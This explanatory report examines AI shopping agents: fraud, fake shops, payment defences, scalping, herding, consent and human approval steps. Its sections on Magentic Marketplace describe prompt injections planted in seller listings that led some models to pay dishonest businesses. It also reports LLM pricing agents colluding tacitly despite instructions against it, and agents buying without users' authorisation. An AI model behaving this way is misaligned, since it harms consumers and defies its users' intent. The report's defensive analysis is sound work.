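A criminal who takes over someone's agent may gain access to its saved accounts and its permission to spend. A criminal can also run a bot and present it to a shop as a customer's agent. This disguise has become more useful now that ordinary customers use software to shop for them. Shops could once block most bots without losing many sales, but doing so now may turn away buyers.

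Banks have the same difficulty. American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* cites an executive at Darwinium, which sells fraud detection, who says banks are not good at telling good bots from bad ones. The article also reports a Darwinium survey in which 48% of respondents allowed AI transactions by default and monitored them afterwards, while 31% blocked them unless explicitly allowed.

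Payment companies want agents to carry proof of identity. Visa's *From bot to buyer* describes its Trusted Agent Protocol, which is meant to let a merchant tell a customer's agent from a hostile bot and see whom the agent works for. Mastercard and Ant International, a Chinese-founded payments group, have their own systems. In September 2026 the three companies proposed shared "Know-Your-Agent" principles for registering and identifying agents. Each company will still apply its own checks and make its own decisions, according to Electronic Payments International, so one may reject an agent that another has approved.

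### The banks' warning

Six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and its New Zealand subsidiary, ASB) published a joint report on agents and shopping on 22 September 2026. They warned that agents were developing faster than the rules and safeguards around them. The banks wrote that people doubted whether an agent would be on their side, feared overspending, wrong purchases and scams, and did not know who would help them if these things happened.

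The banks warn that agents may ask customers for their card details and type them straight into websites, or steer people towards ways of paying that offer weaker protection. The banks want a duty to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customer data. They also want consumers and merchants to be free to choose their AI shopping services, and different systems to work together.

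These proposals would regulate agents but still let the public use them. The banks said they were keen to make agent shopping possible and that customers were enthusiastic. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade body, takes a similar position. Its white paper describes fraud risks and possible gaps in payment law, but the association does not call for immediate new regulation.

Banks know a good deal about payment fraud, but they also have money at stake. They often bear fraud losses and handle disputes, and they earn fees when people pay by card. A warning against other payment methods can therefore protect both customers and the banks' own business. The Express Tribune's account of the report describes risks and customers' worries but gives no count of frauds involving agents, so it is better evidence of what banks expect than of what has happened.

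Mastercard, which sells security for purchases made by agents, reports that a majority of financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly as agents buy more. These are expectations rather than measured losses.

### Laboratory failures and real losses

The 22% rate in *ScamWorld* applies to sites chosen because they were scams, so it does not mean that agents lose 22% of the money they spend or that 22% of their users become victims.

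Figures for real losses cover fraud in general. *ScamWorld* cites an estimate of $442 billion a year worldwide, with shopping scams the most common type. The University of Melbourne's *We love a good sale... so do scammers* cites Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) figures showing that shopping scams were the type most often reported with a financial loss in Australia in 2025. Nearly half of almost 20,000 reports involved a loss, averaging around A$900 per victim. Losses totalled A$8.6 million, 19% more than in the same period of 2024.

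None of these figures separates purchases by agents from purchases by people, and they cover a period before Muse existed. A low count of agent fraud would not be very reassuring yet, because people do not widely use agents to buy things, according to American Banker. A useful figure would compare losses per £1,000 spent with and without an agent at similar shops. Banks could calculate it if they knew which payments came from agents, which is a good reason to support the disclosure they are asking for. The ACCC has backed a formal role for government in monitoring emerging digital technologies, and collecting these numbers could be part of that role.

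### What each defence stops

The card networks combine several defences against fraud, according to a June speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026). Mastercard's Agent Pay uses registered agents, verification, payment tokens and controls that the consumer sets, and Visa's Intelligent Commerce lets approved agents buy within spending limits.

| Defence | Fake shops | Prompt injection | Stolen or impersonated agents | Criminals' own agents |
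|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use payment credential | Protects the card but not the payment | Leaves no reusable card number to leak | Makes copied card details nearly worthless | Leaves fewer card numbers to steal |
| Spending cap | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss from a stolen agent | No effect |
| Verified agent identity | No effect | No effect, because the agent is genuine | Stops most impersonation | Helps shops refuse unknown bots |
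| Checks on the shop | Stops the fakes it recognises | Little effect at an honest shop | Little effect | Catches some of the fake shops they build |

**Single-use credentials**, such as the one-time cards from Stripe's Link wallet, address the banks' worry about agents that type card details into websites. But if the buyer approves a £105 order from a fake shop, the shop still receives the money. A credential that works only at a named shop protects better against prompt injection, because planted text can't send the money elsewhere, though it can still change what the agent orders there. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is working on how to adapt its token and authentication systems to agents.

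**Spending caps** limit losses even when every other defence fails, because they don't depend on recognising the fraud. A cap of £100 per purchase still allows a loss of £1,000 if an agent makes ten bad purchases overnight, so the user also needs a daily or monthly limit. A cap enforced by the payment system is safer than one in the agent's instructions, which the agent may misread. Some agents in *ScamWorld* treated the user's spending limit as approval for unexpected fees, although agents with a stated budget were not clearly more likely to go ahead after raising a concern.

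Verifying an agent's identity shows whose agent is at the checkout, but not whether the shop is honest or whether planted text has misled the agent.

**Checks on the shop** are the most direct answer to fake shops, but existing lists of dangerous sites are slow and incomplete. *ScamWorld* cites research in which Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns people about harmful sites, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took an average of 4.5 days to do so. An agent's provider could add a check just before payment, using a separate model only to judge the site. In *ScamWorld*, models used this way detected 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a purchase. They also wrongly flagged between 0% and 9% of honest sites, depending on the model, so the agent should probably ask the user about a suspicious site instead of automatically refusing to buy.

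A person can also approve each payment, but this protects only those who read what they approve. These measures don't determine who bears the loss when fraud succeeds.

### Do restrictions only bind the honest?

Opponents of restriction argue that criminals will ignore any limit on shopping agents, so limits would take a defense away from honest consumers without hindering attackers. This is largely right about criminals' own agents. Visa reports that bots already test stolen passwords and harvest data on an industrial scale. Building a fake shop doesn't require a shopping agent either. *ScamWorld* restored the missing parts of its scam sites with a coding assistant and an image generator, which would remain available even if governments banned every agent that can pay.

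Restricting agents can reduce losses from prompt injection and stolen agents even if criminals ignore the restrictions, because these attacks exploit the agents of law-abiding users. If fewer people have agents with access to their money, criminals have fewer agents to attack. Limiting what an agent can spend unsupervised also helps, because it reduces what a thief can take through an honest user's agent.

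A rule that requires agents to identify themselves can help against impersonation even though criminals won't register their bots. If nearly all lawful agents comply, a shop can refuse the rest without losing many customers. But shops could then also refuse honest people whose agents have no recognised identity, such as someone who runs OpenClaw at home, unless there is a cheap way to register an agent.

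Restricting agents could also leave people with less help against fake shops, which criminals can now build more easily. A ban on agents that pay could exempt those that only check for scams, and a free checker with no access to anyone's money would keep much of the benefit. But people would have to remember to use it, and the hurried buyers it could help most may forget.

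## Market manipulation, scalping and collusion when many people use agents

Fraud takes money from particular people, but agents can also harm a whole market, including people who have never used an agent. Debates often treat four such harms as one problem, although they come from different people's software.

| Harm | What happens | Whose agents cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Someone invents orders, demand or reviews to mislead others | Mostly sellers' and traders' |
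| Scalping | Someone buys up scarce goods to resell at a higher price | Buyers', working for resellers |
| Herding | Many agents make the same move at about the same time | Buyers' and investors' |
| Collusion | Pricing systems keep prices high without an agreement | Sellers', except in auctions |

A limit on consumers' agents can't prevent most collusion, for example, because shops would keep their pricing software.

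### Fake reviews and false orders

Reviews are cheap to fake, and agents may make faking them more worthwhile. If a product has 40 reviews averaging 4.0 stars, five fake five-star reviews raise its average to 4.1. In the mock shop run by Allouah and colleagues, raising a product's rating by 0.1 increased its chance of being selected from 10% to between 15% and 20%.

Orders can be fake too. A reseller can hold seats in online baskets without paying, so that fans see a sold-out event and turn to resale sites. This is similar to spoofing in financial markets, where a trader places large buy orders, sells while the price is up, and cancels the orders before they go through. Ordinary shoppers' agents have little reason to do this, since faking demand raises the price the shopper is about to pay.

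*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested how well agents resist dishonest sellers. In Microsoft's simulated market, up to 100 customers and 300 businesses each had their own agent. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned them, received proposals and paid for one. The purchase had value for the customer only if it met every requirement, such as empanadas and free parking.

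The researchers then added false claims to some businesses' descriptions, such as a Michelin listing, 50,000 satisfied customers or food poisoning at rival restaurants. They added prompt injections to others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of this planted text. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored most of it, although the most forceful text had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse. Planted text often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and fake awards and reviews also brought it more money.

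Sellers could gain an edge by answering quickly, even without lying. Agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely took the third. This doesn't hurt the buyer if the proposals are equally good, but it gives businesses a reason to spend money on fast replies instead of lower prices.

In the 2025 experiment, lengthening the list of search results from three businesses to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Cheap quotes always helped in the earlier search example because the agent compared them correctly, but most agents in this experiment contacted only a few of the businesses on a long list. A provider could fix part of the problem with ordinary code that waits for several proposals and sorts the suitable ones by price.

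### Ten thousand people and a thousand seats

Suppose 10,000 people each want one of 1,000 concert seats, which go to whoever reaches the checkout first. If nobody has an agent, everyone has a 10% chance. If 100 people have agents that always beat people without them, those 100 get seats and the other 9,900 compete for the remaining 900, which gives them a 9.1% chance each. As more people get these agents, everyone else's chance falls, reaching zero when 1,000 people have them. If all 10,000 people have equally fast agents, everyone has a 10% chance again.

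| People with agents | Chance with an agent | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.1% |
| 500 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 10% | – |

Wide access removes the privilege of the first 100, but until everyone has an agent, people without one get nothing. This is the reverse of Varian's model, where other people's agents lowered prices for everybody. Here the number of seats is fixed, so an agent that gets one takes it from someone else.

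Buyers therefore have the same odds whether everyone uses a bot or no one does. Agents save people from having to sit at a computer when sales open, but they also send the site far more traffic. If a person refreshes the page every ten seconds and an agent checks it ten times a second, 10,000 buyers send 100,000 requests a second instead of 1,000. The odds also stay equal only if all the agents are equally fast. If 100 subscribers pay for a quicker one, everyone else's odds drop back to 9.1%.

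A ban lets people without agents keep competing for seats, though some bots will get through. Suppose 10,000 people want 1,000 seats and 100 of them use bots. If each bot takes one seat, everyone else has a 9.1% chance of getting one. A ban that stops 90 of the bots, leaving their owners to compete like everyone else, raises that chance only to 9.9%. If each bot takes six seats, 400 are left for the other 9,900 people, and the same ban raises their chance from 4.0% to 9.4%. The case for a ban therefore rests mostly on preventing bulk buying.

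Agents can also clog a market without buying anything. Suppose an agent books three restaurant tables for free and cancels two on the day of the meal. If 50 diners' agents do this, they hold 150 tables for 50 dinners, and other people see a full restaurant. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, leave open whether congestion among agents could cancel out the gains from easier search. For restaurants, requiring a deposit would probably solve most of the problem, and it is milder than Resy's outright ban on agents.

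### The BOTS Act as a precedent

The United States has restricted ticket bots since 2016, when Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the Act prohibits getting around the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order of sale. It also bans selling tickets that the seller knows or should know were obtained that way. The Act can therefore apply to a person who evades the controls by hand, but not to an agent that buys within the limit on a site that admits agents.

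Enforcement has been rare. The first case came four years later, in January 2021, against three New York brokers. The FTC announced more than $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. The next major case came in August 2025, against Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2025) reported that the company allegedly used thousands of fictitious Ticketmaster accounts and bought at least 379,776 tickets in 14 months.

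A month later, the FTC and state prosecutors sued Ticketmaster itself and its owner, Live Nation. They accused the companies of letting brokers buy up tickets and resell them at inflated prices, according to CBS News' *FTC accuses Live Nation and Ticketmaster of illegally reselling event tickets*. Live Nation is contesting the case, arguing that the suit punishes Ticketmaster for other people's scalping (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*).

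Two more brokers followed in 2026. In July, Elite Events, a Georgia firm, settled for $10.7 million in penalties, of which it must pay $300,000. It had allegedly used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to one Metallica concert with a limit of six per buyer. The accounts averaged fewer than four tickets each, so none needed to exceed the limit.

In October the Justice Department sued REPS & Company, a San Diego ticket broker. REPS allegedly spent more than $1.3 billion and made a profit of nearly $121 million, or about $6.50 a ticket (Alston, 2026, *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*). For one Beyoncé concert, it allegedly used some 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets and made $833,000, or $109 a ticket (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*). Some events are therefore far more attractive to scalpers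 than others.

A broker could reasonably have treated the Act as a minor business risk, because there were so few cases in ten years and the payments were so small. Scalpers also don't depend on bots. Elite allegedly employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy its tickets, and a ban on consumers' agents would not have affected those buyers.

### Lotteries, identity checks and resale caps

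Organisers can also change how they allocate seats. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 buyers are resellers with 50 accounts each, and their bots always get in first when seats are sold first come, first served.

| Method of sale | Chance for each of the other 9,900 people |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0% |
| First come, first served, one seat per verified person | 9.1% |
| Lottery, one entry per account | 6.7% |
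| Lottery, one entry per verified person | 10% |

A lottery that accepts entries all day removes the advantage of speed, so it reduces traffic and gives people without agents the same chance as everyone else. But resellers can still improve their odds by using extra accounts. They hold 5,000 of the 14,900 entries and win about 336 seats. Identity checks remove the extra accounts, but without a lottery, buyers still compete on speed. With both measures in place, using an agent gives no advantage, so a ban on agents would have no further benefit.

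Verifying people is harder than the table implies. Ticket sellers already look for unique payment cards, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. Elite allegedly got past these checks with invented names, virtual cards and services that disguised where its buyers were. It also used its employees' names, which even a passport check at the time of sale might not catch. Printing a name on each ticket and checking it at the door would catch this, but it slows entry and makes it harder to give a ticket to a friend. Organisers could use these checks only at the events that attract the most scalpers.

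Shearer (2026), in *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, proposes treating resale above face value as an unfair practice. Such a cap would remove the profit motive for buying thousands of tickets to one concert, whether a bot or a person buys them. It wouldn't help a fan who missed the sale and would pay extra, and some resale would probably move to places where nobody checks the price.

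### How pricing software can collude

Sellers can collude without an agreement if each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows how this works in a simulated market, whose units are treated here as pounds. Four sellers each make a product for £1. If they compete, they charge £1.33 and each earns about 8p per potential customer. If they all charge £2.05, the price a monopolist owning all four would set, each earns 20p.

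A seller that cuts its price to £1.50 while the others stay at £2.05 earns 34p, 14p more than if it had not cut. But if all the sellers then charge £1.33 for just two rounds, the seller that cut its price loses 24p compared with keeping its price at £2.05. A seller that expects this response keeps its price high, and customers pay 54% more than they would under competition.

The DRCF listed examples of language-model agents colluding without instructions to do so. The examples, all simulations, covered pricing, bidding, financial markets and decisions about how much to produce.

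The best-known study of collusion between AI agents is *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two agents running GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds, with a record of past prices but no way to talk to each other. They were told to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One version included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The other repeated the importance of profit instead, and led to higher prices than the first, with profits close to a monopolist's.

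To find out why, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plans partway through with text about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, so a regulator who read them could easily miss the reason for the higher prices. In an August 2026 update, the researchers report that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

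Lee tested four newer but very cheap models, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 rounds. These are the results when all four sellers used the same model:

| Model | Average price | Runs with near-monopoly profits, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | £1.91 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | £2.29 | 16 |
| DeepSeek Flash | £1.51 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano | £2.62 | 4 |

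In 14 of the GPT sellers' runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. This hurt both sides and was not a sign of harder competition.

Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA says that businesses remain responsible for prices their AI systems set, which at least gives them a reason to test those systems.

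Some real-world evidence comes from older pricing software. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did.

Shoppers' agents could make collusion between sellers harder or easier. If more buyers compare every price, a seller that cuts its price immediately wins more customers, so undercutting rivals is more tempting. But rivals can see the cut just as quickly and respond before the seller has gained much from it. In auctions, buyers' own agents can collude by keeping bids low at the seller's expense. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour among agents bidding against each other.

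### Herding among shoppers and investors

Copies of the same model can act very much alike. In Lee's experiment, sellers using Gemini opened at £3.00 and sellers using Claude at £2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. But sellers using GPT or DeepSeek opened at widely varying prices, even though they had the same instructions. Consumers' agents will probably act less alike than these sellers did, because their instructions differ.

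Herding is mostly a nuisance in shopping. If a popular model picks the same 80-seat restaurant for 1,000 people on a Saturday night, most of their agents have to search again. Herding could do more damage in investing, because a share's price falls when many people sell at once, and the fall can prompt other agents to sell.

Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 Flash Crash, when share values fell by about $1 trillion within 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse, but the systems belonged to professionals, and most prices recovered the same day.

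There is little direct evidence about small investors' agents, but they might herd less than their owners. People follow each other into shares, as many did with the retailer GameStop in January 2021. An agent that puts a fixed sum into a broad fund every month doesn't react to that kind of excitement. Rules that require owners to approve trades also spread the trades out, because people read their notifications at different times.

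Small investors may have more to fear from professionals' agents than from their own. Hadfield and Koh describe a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which simulated trading algorithms learned to avoid trading aggressively against one another, a form of collusion. According to Fish and colleagues, Gary Gensler raised the concern as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission that AI systems might cooperate on their own to benefit a few sophisticated speculators at other investors' expense.

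### More users or fewer models?

Suppose a million people each have an agent that places a £1,000 order to buy or sell the same company's shares, with either equally likely. The orders nearly cancel out if the agents decide independently, but not if all the agents using the same model trade the same way.

| How the agents decide | Typical gap between buying and selling |
|---|---|
| Independently | £1 million |
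| Ten models with equal shares of users | £316 million |
| Three models with equal shares | £577 million |
| One model | £1 billion |

The gap for a group of models is the total value of the orders multiplied by √(s₁² + s₂² + …), where each s is one model's share of users. The sum under the root is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. A stock that normally trades £50 million a day could absorb the first gap in the table but none of the others.

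Even 100 million independent agents would produce a typical gap of only £10 million, far less than the gap from one million agents spread over ten models. Herding therefore depends much more on how few models the agents run on than on the number of users, although adding users to the same few models makes it worse.

Collusion among sellers doesn't depend on how many consumers have agents. Variety among the sellers' models can reduce it, but not reliably. When two of Lee's sellers used Gemini and two used Claude, 19 of 20 runs ended near monopoly profits, more than with either model alone. When all four used different models, only three runs did, and the average price fell to £1.41. This was the only mixture significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Hadfield and Koh also point out that one supplier could sell pricing agents to competing firms precisely because the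 agents keep prices high together. They call this "backdoor collusion".

Manipulation becomes more profitable as more people use agents, and if the agents share a model, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. But a mix of models can leave more people exposed if some are easier to trick. In Microsoft's market, customers would have been safer if all of them had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 than if half had used GPT-4o, at least until someone found a trick that worked on Claude.

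Scalping depends on how many accounts each reseller can open and whether being faster gets them a seat. It has little to do with how many AI models there are. A hundred resellers with 50 accounts each take the same seats whether their bots run on one model or on a hundred.

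## Consent, control and the value of choosing for oneself

Some critics would limit shopping agents even if they always found the right product at the right price, with no fraud or market manipulation, because they think people lose something when they stop choosing for themselves.

### What people get from shopping

In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that people express their values when they buy fair-trade coffee or boycott a company, and learn what they like by browsing. An agent that learns from past purchases may keep buying for the person its user used to be, which they call "freezing the self". They also argue that people show care by choosing presents, and that comparing offers teaches habits of thrift and judgement that people use as citizens.

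*What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) cites psychological evidence that looking forward to a purchase can bring more happiness than the purchase itself. It also describes a study in which people booking trips were told that their choices were predictable, and then deliberately chose options that didn't match their stated preferences. They apparently accepted a worse trip to feel that they had chosen it.

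The two professors expect economic losses too, mainly because agents may steer people and encourage them to spend more. But most of their argument would apply even to a perfectly loyal agent.

How much people would lose depends on the purchase and on what the agent does. Someone who approves a holiday that an agent has found can still look forward to it for months. The claim about civic habits is the hardest to test, because a person who stops comparing toothpaste prices may spend the time comparing schools or political parties.

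One reply is that delegating is also a choice. A couple who hire a wedding planner haven't lost control of their wedding, and few people use purchases such as bin bags to express themselves. Bartholomew and Becher accept that much shopping is mundane. One remedy they propose is an "off button", which would let people turn automation off when choosing a gift or joining a boycott. This would give users more control without restricting who can use agents.

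Their argument is stronger if other people's use of agents takes away the choice to shop without one. If most customers send agents, a shop might stop maintaining pages that humans can use, or offer its best prices only to software. An off button would then be of little use. But requiring shops to keep serving people directly would address this better than limiting agents.

### Shoes, groceries and insurance

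A mandate can cover one purchase, a class of purchases or an open-ended goal.

| Instruction | What the buyer decides | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy these shoes in size 7 from this shop for £90" | Product, seller and price | Almost nothing |
| "Buy the weekly groceries for under £80" | Type of goods and weekly limit | Brands, quantities and substitutes |
| "Keep my insurance good value" | The aim | Insurer, price, cover, timing, and what "good value" means |

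We can tell whether the buyer is still choosing by checking whether their instruction would show that a purchase was wrong. A pair of boots clearly breaks the shoe instruction, and a £95 basket breaks the grocery one. But suppose the agent finds a policy that costs £40 less and makes the customer pay the first £500 of any claim instead of the first £250. We can't tell from the insurance instruction whether that is good value, so the agent has to decide both what counts as good value and which policy to buy, and the customer has chosen only the agent.

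Such consent can still be genuine. People hand their savings to fund managers on similar terms, but they have no clear instruction to check the results against, so they rely on the manager's loyalty and competence.

An agent's purchases can also drift from what the consumer wants while staying within the class they consented to. The weekly £80 limit authorises up to £4,160 a year. If a household used to spend £60 a week and its agent spends £79, the household pays £988 more a year without the agent breaking the limit. An insurance mandate given in January may also no longer suit someone who develops a heart condition in March. An expiry date on the consent would at least make the agent ask again.

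A buyer can turn the insurance goal into a rule, such as "switch if the premium falls by at least £30 and no part of the cover gets worse". The agent still finds the policy and makes the switch, but the buyer has decided what counts as an improvement.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) examines when people would let an agent buy without asking. Fifteen people made 270 judgements about imaginary purchases of clothes and hotel rooms, as if they were the shopper described. They could tell the agent not to buy, to ask first or to buy automatically. Even when the item suited the shopper, had a normal price and was returnable, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgements. They allowed automatic purchase in 50% of judgements about hotels but only 25% of those about clothes. This fits the idea that people care more about choosing things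 that express who they are, though the study did not test the reason.

The researchers then told 16 AI models that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want interruptions unless truly necessary. Depending on the model, the agents bought in 39% to 87% of cases where a participant had not authorised an automatic purchase. They also bought 89% of the clothes described as a poor match for the user's taste. These rates are partly due to the instructions, which pushed the models to finish the purchase. But the results suggest a different danger from freezing the self, because the agents often gave the user's taste little weight when buying clothes.

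### Does an approval step catch mistakes?

An agent can ask people who want to keep the final decision to approve each purchase, but this safeguard protects them only if they notice when something is wrong.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 22 adults and 16 mock websites, each containing one manipulative design. Each person completed eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching a recording of it. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and they could pause it or skip the task if they disagreed.

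| Manipulative design | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% |
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Misleading demand to create an account | 40% | 25% |

Across all 16 designs, people did better with the agent on ten, equally well on four and worse on two. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but its figures don't support that. Each percentage comes from at most about a dozen people. Operator was the most careful of the six agents in an earlier round of tests, so a less careful agent might have led to worse results.

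People often avoided a trick without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One approved its choice of bin bags without really choosing them, then revisited the site and decided they were probably too small.

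Another set of experiments dealt more with ordinary error than with manipulation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, mostly or entirely technology company employees. In the first, participants used a web agent to put a pizza in a basket and to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The pizza order was wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and the aquarium answer was wrong in 10 of 12. In six of those attempts the agent had guessed the child's ticket price, and only three of the six participants noticed.

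The researchers later built a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A well-designed approval screen can therefore reassure people without protecting them from the agent's mistakes.

The two studies suggest that approval works best when a problem, such as an extra item in the basket or shoes in the wrong colour, is visible and easy to compare with the request. It works much less well when the buyer would have to know about something missing from the screen, such as a better insurance policy that the agent overlooked.

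### Why people stop reading the prompts

Frequent prompts can lead people to approve by reflex, as Meta's executives warned, and an agent's repeated success encourages the habit. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In a follow-up experiment, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily spotted mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that didn't, while feeling highly confident. The tasks involved programming, but an unsuitable insurance policy can also show no visible sign of a problem.

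People also rely on poor shortcuts when they do check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which users treated fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. A neat summary of why the agent chose a product could mislead a shopper in the same way.

Asking for approval less often can protect users better. Suppose an agent sends 50 approval requests a month, one of them for a bad purchase, and its user reads only five carefully. If the user can't tell which requests matter, the chance of reading the bad one carefully is 10%. Now suppose the agent asks only about the ten riskiest purchases, and these include the bad one 80% of the time. If the user still reads five carefully, the chance rises to 40%, even though the agent makes the bad purchase without asking 20% of the time.

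Shimizu and colleagues tried something similar by having a second model check whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask. With the most permissive instructions, the agent asked 181 times, compared with 657 if it had asked every time, and the check stopped every automatic purchase where the evidence was missing or contradictory. The researchers had planted those faults and designed the check to find them, so it would probably work less well in a real shop.

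When users are asked to check an agent's work also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with a few checks along the way. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, which also reduced the average time to finish the task correctly by about 14%. This doesn't support asking at every step, and one person in the researchers' earlier interviews said that checking everything would be worse than doing the task without an agent.

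### Limits, delays and returns

A buyer has to set a limit only once, and agents follow clear numerical limits well. When an item cost 20% more than the shopper's stated maximum, the models in the Shimizu experiment bought it in only 0.4% of cases. Below the maximum, the price made almost no difference to whether they bought under permissive instructions, so a limit of £80 gave little protection against paying £75 for something worth £40.

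More detailed rules helped, but not reliably. When Shimizu and colleagues gave each model a short list of rules based on one participant's judgements, the share of unauthorised cases in which the models still bought fell to between 11% and 48%. The researchers also cite a 2026 study by Ting Yan in which writing their own rules protected users less than approving each action did.

A delay before payment gives the user time to object. The agent might announce a grocery order in the evening and pay the next morning unless the user cancels. Unlike an approval request, this treats silence as a yes, so a busy user still gets the groceries but may also get the agent's mistakes. Delays can help people who buy on impulse, but they are useless for concert tickets that sell out in minutes. None of these experiments tested such a delay, so the case for one rests on reasoning.

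Easy reversal works when the buyer discovers the problem in time. A buyer will notice on the first day that shoes pinch, but may not discover a gap in an insurance policy for years. Agents don't reliably account for this difference. Models held back from 92% of non-returnable clothes purchases under the most cautious instructions, but only 17% under the most permissive. A provider could enforce a fixed rule that the agent must ask before any purchase the buyer can't undo.

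For the named shoes, a second approval adds little if the product and price match exactly. For groceries, a weekly limit and a few hours to cancel are probably enough. An insurance switch should have an approval screen showing which parts of the cover would change, because neither a price limit nor a right to cancel protects customers from an exclusion they don't know about.

### What people say they would delegate

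Mills reports that one in five UK adults are already open to AI making decisions for them. The figure comes from the Yonder survey of 5,026 people, run online from 21 to 29 April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* gives the survey's wording. Each person read about one area of finance, first with an AI that only recommends, then one that asks permission each time, and finally one that acts alone. After each description, they rated how likely they would be "to use something like this, if it were available to you now".

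Only 4% said they would definitely let the AI act alone and 16% said they probably would, while 68% said they would not. The description limited the AI to situations the user had specified in advance. In the insurance version, for example, it could cut costs while keeping "a set level of cover". The 20% who were willing therefore accepted something closer to the grocery mandate than to an open-ended goal. Insurance was the most popular area, with 46% willing to take recommendations, 39% to approve each action and 24% to let the AI act alone.

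These answers may not predict behaviour well. Only 13% of respondents would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, which many of these services would need. So at least a third of those who liked the idea of an autonomous service did not agree to give an AI this access.

Shopping surveys show a similar reluctance. Shimizu and colleagues cite a 2026 report of an Accenture survey in which 74% of 25,590 people would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. One participant in the FCA's March 2026 focus groups in London and Leeds welcomed suggestions but added that "at the end of the day, it's my decision".

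Actual delegation was much rarer. In the Yonder survey, 630 people had used AI while shopping for or using a financial product in the previous year. Of these, 9%, or about 1% of the whole sample, had given it continuing access to their data, accounts or software, and the AI didn't necessarily buy or switch anything for them. Across the six products with figures, 62% to 80% of AI users compared the AI's advice with other information, and 14% to 25% followed its suggestion. Few autonomous services were available at the time, which partly explains the low use. Muse's 11 million users in the United States and Canada show that many people want an agent, but not how many let it buy things.

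### Vulnerable adults and children

The people most willing to delegate are not always those best able to supervise an agent. In the Yonder survey, 28% of financially vulnerable people would use an AI that acts alone, compared with 20% of all adults. Among regular AI users, 51% of those who trusted AI to avoid misleading them and to admit what it doesn't know would use one, compared with 21% of those who did not. The trusting group was also more likely to believe, wrongly, that they could make a formal complaint if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice (39% against 18%).

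This is a reason for stronger default protections, but not for excluding vulnerable people. Someone who can't see a website or use a mouse may have more control over their shopping by using an agent than by relying on a relative. A person who overspends during periods of mental illness could tell an agent in advance to delay large purchases or alert a trusted friend. Rules based on the size and reversibility of the purchase would protect such people without requiring anyone to prove they are competent to shop.

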